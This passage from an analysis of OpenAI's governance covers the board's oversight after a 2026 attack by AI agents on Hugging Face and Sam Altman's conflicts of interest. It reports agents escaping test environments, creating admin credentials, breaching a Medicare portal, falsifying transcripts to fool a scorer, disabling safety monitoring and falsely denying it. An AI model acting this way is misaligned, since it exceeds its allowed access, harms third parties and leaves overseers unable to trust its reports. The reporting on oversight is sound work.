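The first known contact between management and the SSC about the attack appears in OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, in which OpenAI wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls "and their impact". The controls were slowing research, so the briefings may have covered that slowdown as well as whether the controls worked.

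OpenAI then gave two different descriptions of the committee's role. On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Four days later, OpenAI wrote that it would go over the matter with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group after completing its own review. A committee that oversees an investigation can choose what to ask and whom to interview, but one that sees only the finished findings depends on the questions management chose. OpenAI has not explained which role the committee had.

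OpenAI's technical report suggests that executives ran the investigation. The teams involved "reported regularly" to executive leadership, and outside lawyers brought in technical experts, including the security company CrowdStrike. The report mentions the Safety and Security Committee only in its final paragraph, which describes the committee's general role and says that OpenAI's "established safety governance processes" had reviewed the investigation. The report does not describe anything the committee asked for or changed.

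Management had to lead the emergency response because directors cannot repair a network. But the investigation also concerned management's own decisions, including the restart. The board hired WilmerHale to investigate after Altman's firing, but the SSC is not known to have hired an outside investigator for the 2026 incidents.

No director appears to have spoken publicly for the board about the attack. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about it on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. Christiano, who joined the board after the attack, has written about the risk of losing control of AI, but he was explaining his own decision to join.

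### What the two reports found

OpenAI admitted fault when it published its findings on 26 August. It called the attack a "warning shot", wrote that it "should never have occurred" and counted its own weak response to early signs among the causes. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

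OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to a training run that contributed to the research model. The training had rewarded attempts to get around the limits of test environments, and these attempts had become more common during the run. Directors could not have been expected to find this themselves, but it gives them another reason to ask for regular reports about misbehaviour in training, well before anyone proposes a release.

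The three outside researchers found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. But people who oversee AI agents rely on such transcripts, and so does any committee that gets its information from those people.

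Neither investigation explained why the warnings were not passed on further. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

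OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but it does not seem to have published the results. It is also strengthening its incident response plan to specify which behaviours staff must report, which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a test. The published outline does not state when anyone must tell the SSC. A full version might, but if it doesn't, adding that rule would be one of the easiest improvements OpenAI could make.

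### Other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents in 2026, so what the committee knew matters more. A day before OpenAI disclosed the attack, it described another model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had paused that model. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had also seen its models go beyond the limits of their tests.

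*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports another incident, on 19 July, in which a separate internal model related to Astra used material that earlier agents had left behind to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI says that the later stages of this model's training, which shape much of a model's behaviour, differed from Astra's. The SSC would have needed to know about both the incident and the difference in training before Astra's release in September.

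By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

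The date OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach is not public. If OpenAI found it only while searching old records after the attack on Hugging Face, some of the delay before September was unavoidable. If staff had known since June, someone decided not to tell a foreign government for about three months, and the SSC should have heard about that decision. The same uncertainty applies to most of the 19 cases. OpenAI has reviewed millions of old training and test records since July, so it may have learned of many incidents long after they happened. But according to Not For Private Gain, one employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so some staff knew that the attack was not an isolated event.

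Problems continued after OpenAI announced its reforms. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two recent cases on 20 October in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the cases, since the public probably wouldn't have learned of them otherwise. They show why directors need more than an assurance that monitoring is now in place.

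### Inquiries by governments

Government investigators can demand the records that outside researchers could not see. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details about the attack, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. California's attorney general opened an investigation in early September and sued OpenAI in November.

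On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as part of a wider inquiry into whether AI companies are putting consumers at risk. Because the inquiry is about harm to consumers, the agency may not examine what OpenAI's directors knew.

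California's attorney general is better placed to find out when the SSC learned of each incident, because he meets regularly with the nonprofit's directors and could ask them. No answer had become public by early December 2026.

The European Union's rules may not cover the attack. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to EU officials, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never sold the model mainly responsible. Models kept inside a company can therefore fall outside a regulator's rules, which leaves more of their oversight to the company's board.

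### The committee's time and staff

Few part-time directors could follow all this without help. The three outside researchers worked full days on a single week of agent activity and used AI models to analyse more than a thousand transcripts, but still had to leave out most of OpenAI's decisions. The SSC is responsible for all of OpenAI's models and tests, and its members have other jobs or commitments.

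Even a few analysts who worked only for the SSC could read incident reports, talk to engineers and tell the directors which problems needed their attention. The committee would not need to match OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone doing this work. The nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own.

The nonprofit's known senior hires work on grants. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its funding for AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen leads its funding for life sciences. This fits chairman Bret Taylor's testimony in Musk v. Altman that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He testified before the attack, but OpenAI does not seem to have described the nonprofit's oversight work more fully since.

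Money is unlikely to stop the nonprofit from hiring its own analysts. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and ten analysts at $1 million each would cost 1% of that. The company must also supply staff if the nonprofit needs them, but people on loan might hesitate to criticise managers they would later return to, so it would be better for the nonprofit to hire its own.

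OpenAI's known response to these concerns is general. Its technical report states that the SSC "provides independent Board-level oversight" but doesn't describe the committee's staff, budget or access to models. No oversight hire appears to have become public between September and early December. Christiano's appointment gave the SSC a second expert in AI safety, which should help it ask better questions, but he is another director with limited time.

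### The outside assessors

The researchers to whom OpenAI gave access in November could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff. They work inside the company, and at least one group will report to the SSC as well as to the public. The table summarises their tasks, based on the terms Apollo Research and Transluce published and on OpenAI's descriptions as quoted by Mowshowitz.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
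|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
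| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the SSC will receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the SSC. If that fails, Transluce can take its concerns to the SSC directly.

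The second role could matter a lot because Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. An internal model drove the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the public would not learn about it from the report, but Kolter and Christiano would. The committee would then have both evidence from people who do not work for management and the power to act on it.

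Management still controls much of what the assessors can see. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman had promised.

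Apollo Research also may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees may be reluctant to speak openly to Apollo, because OpenAI dismissed METR's former technical contact in October after a dispute over how he had shared information.

In September, OpenAI asked assessors to allow time to fix problems before publishing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That limit is reasonable, because publishing an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers. Apollo Research says that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work as essential to the agreement.

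The section on oversight and dispute resolution in OpenAI's announcement covers the whole programme, so the other assessors probably have a similar route to the SSC. It is unclear whether the committee must answer a complaint by a deadline, or whether executives must accept its answer. Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. Its pilot should end in January 2027. If a dispute reaches the SSC before then, Transluce's report may be the first outside account of how the committee handles a disagreement with management.

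## How the board has dealt with the chief executive

The directors' greatest power over Altman is to fire him. Their predecessors did so in 2023 but could not keep him out, which may have made it harder to fire him again. The directors also have smaller powers they can use more often, to decide what he earns and whether OpenAI does business with companies he has invested in.

### Whether the directors could fire him again

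In principle, firing Altman would be easy. The company's board presumably appoints its chief executive, as boards of American corporations normally do, so five of its nine directors could vote to remove him. If the directors refused to act, the nonprofit's board could replace them.

In practice, directors who wanted to remove Altman would have to consider who might leave with him. Fortune (2023) attributed his return to the threat of a "brain drain". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match their pay. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Nadella testified that Microsoft had made plans to hire Altman and his staff if necessary, but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Even without such a demand, a job offer to the whole staff put pressure on the board.

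Suppose a director discovers that Altman has misled the board about a safety test. Replacing him might make this less likely to happen again. But if half the safety researchers followed him to a competitor, his removal could make advanced AI more dangerous. A conscientious director might therefore keep a chief executive he or she does not trust. So the threat of dismissal probably deters Altman only from conduct bad enough that the board would accept that risk to remove him.

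Defenders of the present board can reply that it is larger and would be better prepared to fire Altman. In 2023 four directors acted in secret, told the staff almost nothing and had no permanent successor ready. Sutskever called the attempt a "Hail Mary" in his testimony. The present directors include a former general counsel and several people who have run large organisations, and they could choose a successor and speak to investors before acting. If investors sued them for firing Altman over safety, they could defend themselves by citing the attorney-general agreements, which bar them from weighing stockholders' losses in safety decisions.

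The reply is more convincing about preparation than about the law. The old board's legal power was never in serious doubt, and no attorney general can order engineers to keep working for OpenAI. A larger board also has to persuade more people before Altman hears about a plan to remove him.

Finding a successor might be easier this time. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, some shareholders privately doubt that Altman should lead OpenAI through a stock-market listing and have suggested Taylor instead. Investors might therefore not all side with Altman again. But if Taylor were the likely replacement, he would have a personal interest in the vote.

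The staff's incentives have changed as well. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, puts the workforce at 4,000. A rival would need about $6 billion to match that average for all of them, so Nadella's promise would now cost far more to repeat. Employees who left might also give up unvested shares shortly before a listing. Staff would still have good reason to oppose anything that could spoil the listing, including the sudden removal of the chief executive, so they might protest as loudly as in 2023 but be less willing to leave.

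Some directors may also know too little about why the first attempt happened. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an account in which Altman said he believed every director who joined after his reinstatement had received an oral briefing about the law firm's review. An anonymous source with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". If the source is right, at least one director has had to judge Altman without hearing what the investigators found.

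### Pay and equity

Boards usually influence a chief executive through pay, especially shares that depend on meeting certain goals. OpenAI's directors have little influence of this kind over Altman because he has no direct equity in the company. Fore gives his salary as $76,000, while Business Today gives $66,000 for 2024.

In September 2024 the press reported that OpenAI planned to turn its core business into a for-profit benefit corporation and give Altman a stake for the first time. One report mentioned 7%, which would have been worth about $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was seeking. Taylor said the board had discussed giving Altman equity but had not discussed figures or made a decision (Reuters, *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*). Altman told employees the same day that there was no plan for a "giant equity stake" (NBC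 Boston, *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*).

At that meeting, Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said investors were concerned that he had no stake, according to Fortune (2024). Their concern is understandable, since a chief executive with shares loses money when the company does badly. But the nonprofit has reason to want him to have no stake. Altman usually decides whether to release a model, and a 7% stake, worth about $60 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, would give him a very strong personal reason to release models quickly.

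Altman still had no equity in OpenAI in February 2026, four months after the restructuring closed. In October he again explained his lack of equity, telling Vanity Fair that if OpenAI's share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). OpenAI does not seem to have announced a grant to him since.

The directors may have refused Altman a stake, postponed the question until after the listing, or never received a request. A refusal would be one of the best examples of the board's independence, particularly since investors wanted the grant. But Altman showed little enthusiasm for a large stake in his 2024 comments, so it is not clear that anyone denied him something he wanted.

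Altman owns no OpenAI shares, and most of his known wealth is in other companies. This protects the mission from one conflict of interest but makes another more important, because several of those companies do business with OpenAI.

### The $2 billion in outside investments

During the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the value of his stakes at the end of 2025. The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops drugs against ageing. Forbes estimated his net worth at $4 billion.

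Some of the directors who fired Altman felt they knew too little about his investments to tell how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. According to Business Today, the new board introduced stricter rules on conflicts of interest and an audit committee to review them, but OpenAI never published the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether any particular deal followed the rules.

The table shows what is known about six deals or proposals, mainly from Altman's testimony and the Journal's reporting.

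| Deal or proposal | Altman's interest | His part in it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion agreement on future power, 2024 | Roughly a third of Helion | Suggested working with Helion; says he was recused and did not sign | Not public |
| Reddit content deal, May 2024 | Shares worth over $600 million when Reddit listed that year | Joined the negotiations | The board was to approve final terms |
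| Backing for Merge Labs, announced January 2026 | Helped set it up and sits on its board, but has no equity | Not public | Not public |
| Cerebras computing contract, early 2026 | Shares worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| Proposed investment of about $500 million in Helion | Roughly a third of Helion | Proposed it, but was recused from the formal decision | OpenAI declined; who decided is not public |
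| Second Helion agreement, March 2026 | Roughly a third of Helion | Says he knew of it but not its details | Not public |

Taylor chairs both boards and testified the day before Altman, so he could have explained how directors handled these conflicts. But the best-known parts of his testimony concern Musk's takeover offer and the nonprofit's role as a grantmaker. Most of what is known about the recusals therefore comes from Altman, who had the conflicts.

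### Helion

Altman chaired the board of the fusion company Helion from 2015 until he stepped down in March 2026, and invested $375 million in it in 2021. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore a deal with Helion and vouched for it. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the proposed energy agreement seemed "super out of left field" because Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale, according to the news site Local News Matters (2026). She also said that Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion and had not voted.

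Zilis has children with Musk, who was suing Altman, but her testimony about the disclosure helps Altman. It also narrows the old directors' complaint, because they knew about Altman's largest outside investment and so presumably objected to his many others. The Journal found that he has stakes in hundreds of startups.

OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024, after the new board had taken over. It gave OpenAI a chance to buy power in the future. OpenAI had not bought or received any power by the time of the trial.

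Altman later proposed a much riskier deal for OpenAI, in which it would put about $500 million into a funding round that valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. Helion was short of cash and behind on its technical promises. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of the company. The value of Altman's stake would have risen on paper from about $1.65 billion to roughly $10 billion.

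OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some avoided an internal chat channel about the deal because they feared their messages could end up in court. Because the investment would enrich their chief executive, telling him it was a bad idea could also have hurt their careers. An outside adviser who reported only to the directors would have had less to fear.

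OpenAI declined to invest in Helion and instead obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from it by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. This is probably the second agreement that Altman mentioned in court. A right to buy power is much safer than an investment because OpenAI may choose not to use it if Helion fails, although the full terms are not public.

The agreement still helped Altman, since Helion has cited it to potential investors. Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, invested in Helion in June. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article that draws on the Journal's reporting, puts Helion's valuation after that investment at $15.5 billion and Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more. His stake had therefore more than doubled in value within six months, even though OpenAI had refused to invest.

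### What stepping aside meant

Altman called his part in the Reddit negotiations a "standard corporate recusal" and said he had also recused himself on Helion. When Molo asked what the Helion recusal covered, Altman said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. He could therefore still suggest a deal and recommend it to colleagues before anyone voted.

Recusal of this kind keeps an executive's vote out of a decision, but he can still influence the people who prepare it. This may not matter for a small contract, but it matters more when the chief executive thought of the deal and his staff must find reasons to turn it down.

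Altman's role in the Reddit deal was larger. OpenAI agreed to a $200 million data deal with Reddit while he held a large stake in the company. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. Other people were in the room, and the directors were to approve the final terms.

If his account is right, the directors knew about the conflict and chose to have him negotiate anyway. That may have been sensible, because a lawsuit could have been expensive and a negotiator who lacked the background might have got worse terms. But a more cautious board would have asked him to brief another negotiator and then stay out of the talks. Nothing public shows whether the directors considered this or compared the price with those of similar deals.

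Recusal at OpenAI also cannot cover deals that OpenAI is not part of. While the Japanese company SoftBank was finalising its $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to back Helion as well, according to Business Today. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself. SoftBank may have had its own reasons to invest in Helion, but it also had a reason to please Altman, whose company it was about to fund. A good conflict policy would require Altman to tell the directors before making such a request. It is unclear whether OpenAI's policy requires this.

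### Cerebras

The Cerebras contract is much larger than the Helion deals, but Altman has less to gain from it. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing power from the chipmaker over three years. The American Bazaar put the contract's value above $10 billion. Others have since put it at about $20 billion, so the contract may have grown.

Altman's shares in Cerebras were worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. Wallstreetcn reports that they rose more than sixfold in value over the next six months, as Cerebras prepared to go public with OpenAI as a major customer. That would make them worth about $20 million, or half a percent of his estimated fortune. A stake that small is unlikely to have decided which chips OpenAI bought. OpenAI also had a good business reason for its contract with Cerebras, because it wanted an alternative to the chipmaker Nvidia.

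Altman was not the only person at OpenAI with an interest in Cerebras. Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed in court that he has stakes in both Cerebras and Helion, and D'Angelo, a director on both boards, owns Cerebras shares. The president is an obvious person to take over negotiations when a chief executive steps aside, but Brockman had the same conflict as Altman. He also owns part of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee (2026), so his finances are tied to Altman's more generally.

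The directors without Cerebras shares could still have reviewed the contract properly. There seems to be no public record of whether they did, or of whether D'Angelo recused himself. He has shown he will vote against Altman, but that isn't evidence of how he would vote on his own investments.

### Inquiries by Congress and the states

Two groups of politicians began asking about these conflicts in May 2026. On 8 May James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, told Altman in a letter that the committee was investigating whether charities' money was being used to inflate the value of companies that the charities' leaders had invested in. He cited Helion as an example.

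Comer asked OpenAI for a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, all documents about the committee since 2015, and every version of the company's conflict policy, by 22 May. The documents could show whether the committee met before a deal, what it knew and whether it attached conditions. It is unclear whether OpenAI supplied them, and there seems to be no known public reply from the company.

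Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's listing documents closely. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" (West Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They were worried about public employees' pensions. State pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, because many invest in funds that hold most large listed companies (Bloomberg Government, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026)). The SEC declined to comment.

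Both letters relied heavily on press reports, and neither proves that Altman or the board did anything wrong. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have the clearest authority over the nonprofit, did not sign the letter to the SEC. They may have been satisfied with what they knew, or may have preferred to ask OpenAI privately.

In court, Altman denied Musk's claims of self-dealing, citing his recusals. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had left Helion's board so that the two companies could explore a partnership. This is a reasonable defence of his conduct, but it doesn't cover what the directors did after he recused himself.

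The trial did not settle whether OpenAI's governance had been adequate. David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI's and Altman's practices were inconsistent with nonprofit customs. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, said that Schizer's testimony was repeatedly wrong. The jury did not have to choose between them because it found that Musk had sued too late.

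A prospectus may reveal more than either letter. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the listing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments and of OpenAI's related-party transactions (deals with its investors, directors, executives or companies connected to them).

Readers of the prospectus will need to separate Altman's interests from those of other related parties. Wallstreetcn, citing The Information, reports that related parties received 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026. Much of that went to large investors that also supply computing power, such as Microsoft, so the total is a poor measure of how much OpenAI's deals benefit Altman.

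### Whether the board has refused him anything

OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion is the clearest known case of the company rejecting a proposal from Altman that was valuable to him. The published accounts do not show who made the decision. If the directors did, it is strong evidence that they can act against his wishes. But employees had objected, and Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI dropped the idea only because of strong internal protests. Managers may have rejected it before the directors had to.

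Shopifreaks (2026), a newsletter that summarised the Journal's report, wrote that some employees and directors were unaware of Altman's proposals or uncomfortable with them. It does not make clear which directors knew what. If some directors learned of the Helion proposal only from colleagues or the press, the conflict-of-interest rules did not work well, even though the result was good.

The newsletter also describes a proposal Altman made in the summer of 2025 for OpenAI to buy the rocket maker Stoke Space or take a controlling stake in it, partly to build data centres in space. His family office had invested in Stoke. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active. Nobody has said publicly whether the directors ended them, Stoke lost interest or Altman changed his mind. In February 2026 he called data centres in space "ridiculous".

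Altman's removal from the Safety and Security Committee in 2024 also reduced his authority, though it is not known whether he objected. There seems to be no known case of the present board publicly correcting Altman. Taylor's 2024 statement about equity came closest to commenting on Altman's position, and it did not contradict him. In 2026, when the Journal asked about Altman's investments, Taylor called him "uniquely qualified" to lead the company.

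Public support of this kind is weak evidence that the directors defer to him. A chairman who criticised the chief executive in public could frighten employees and investors, and most boards would rather correct an executive privately or replace him. OpenAI's directors have even more reason to be discreet after what happened in 2023.

The directors have less excuse for their silence about the conflict policy. Publishing it would not reveal anything useful to competitors, and it would not embarrass Altman if he has followed it. The directors could also say who turned down the Helion investment. If they did so themselves, that decision would be some of the best evidence of their independence.
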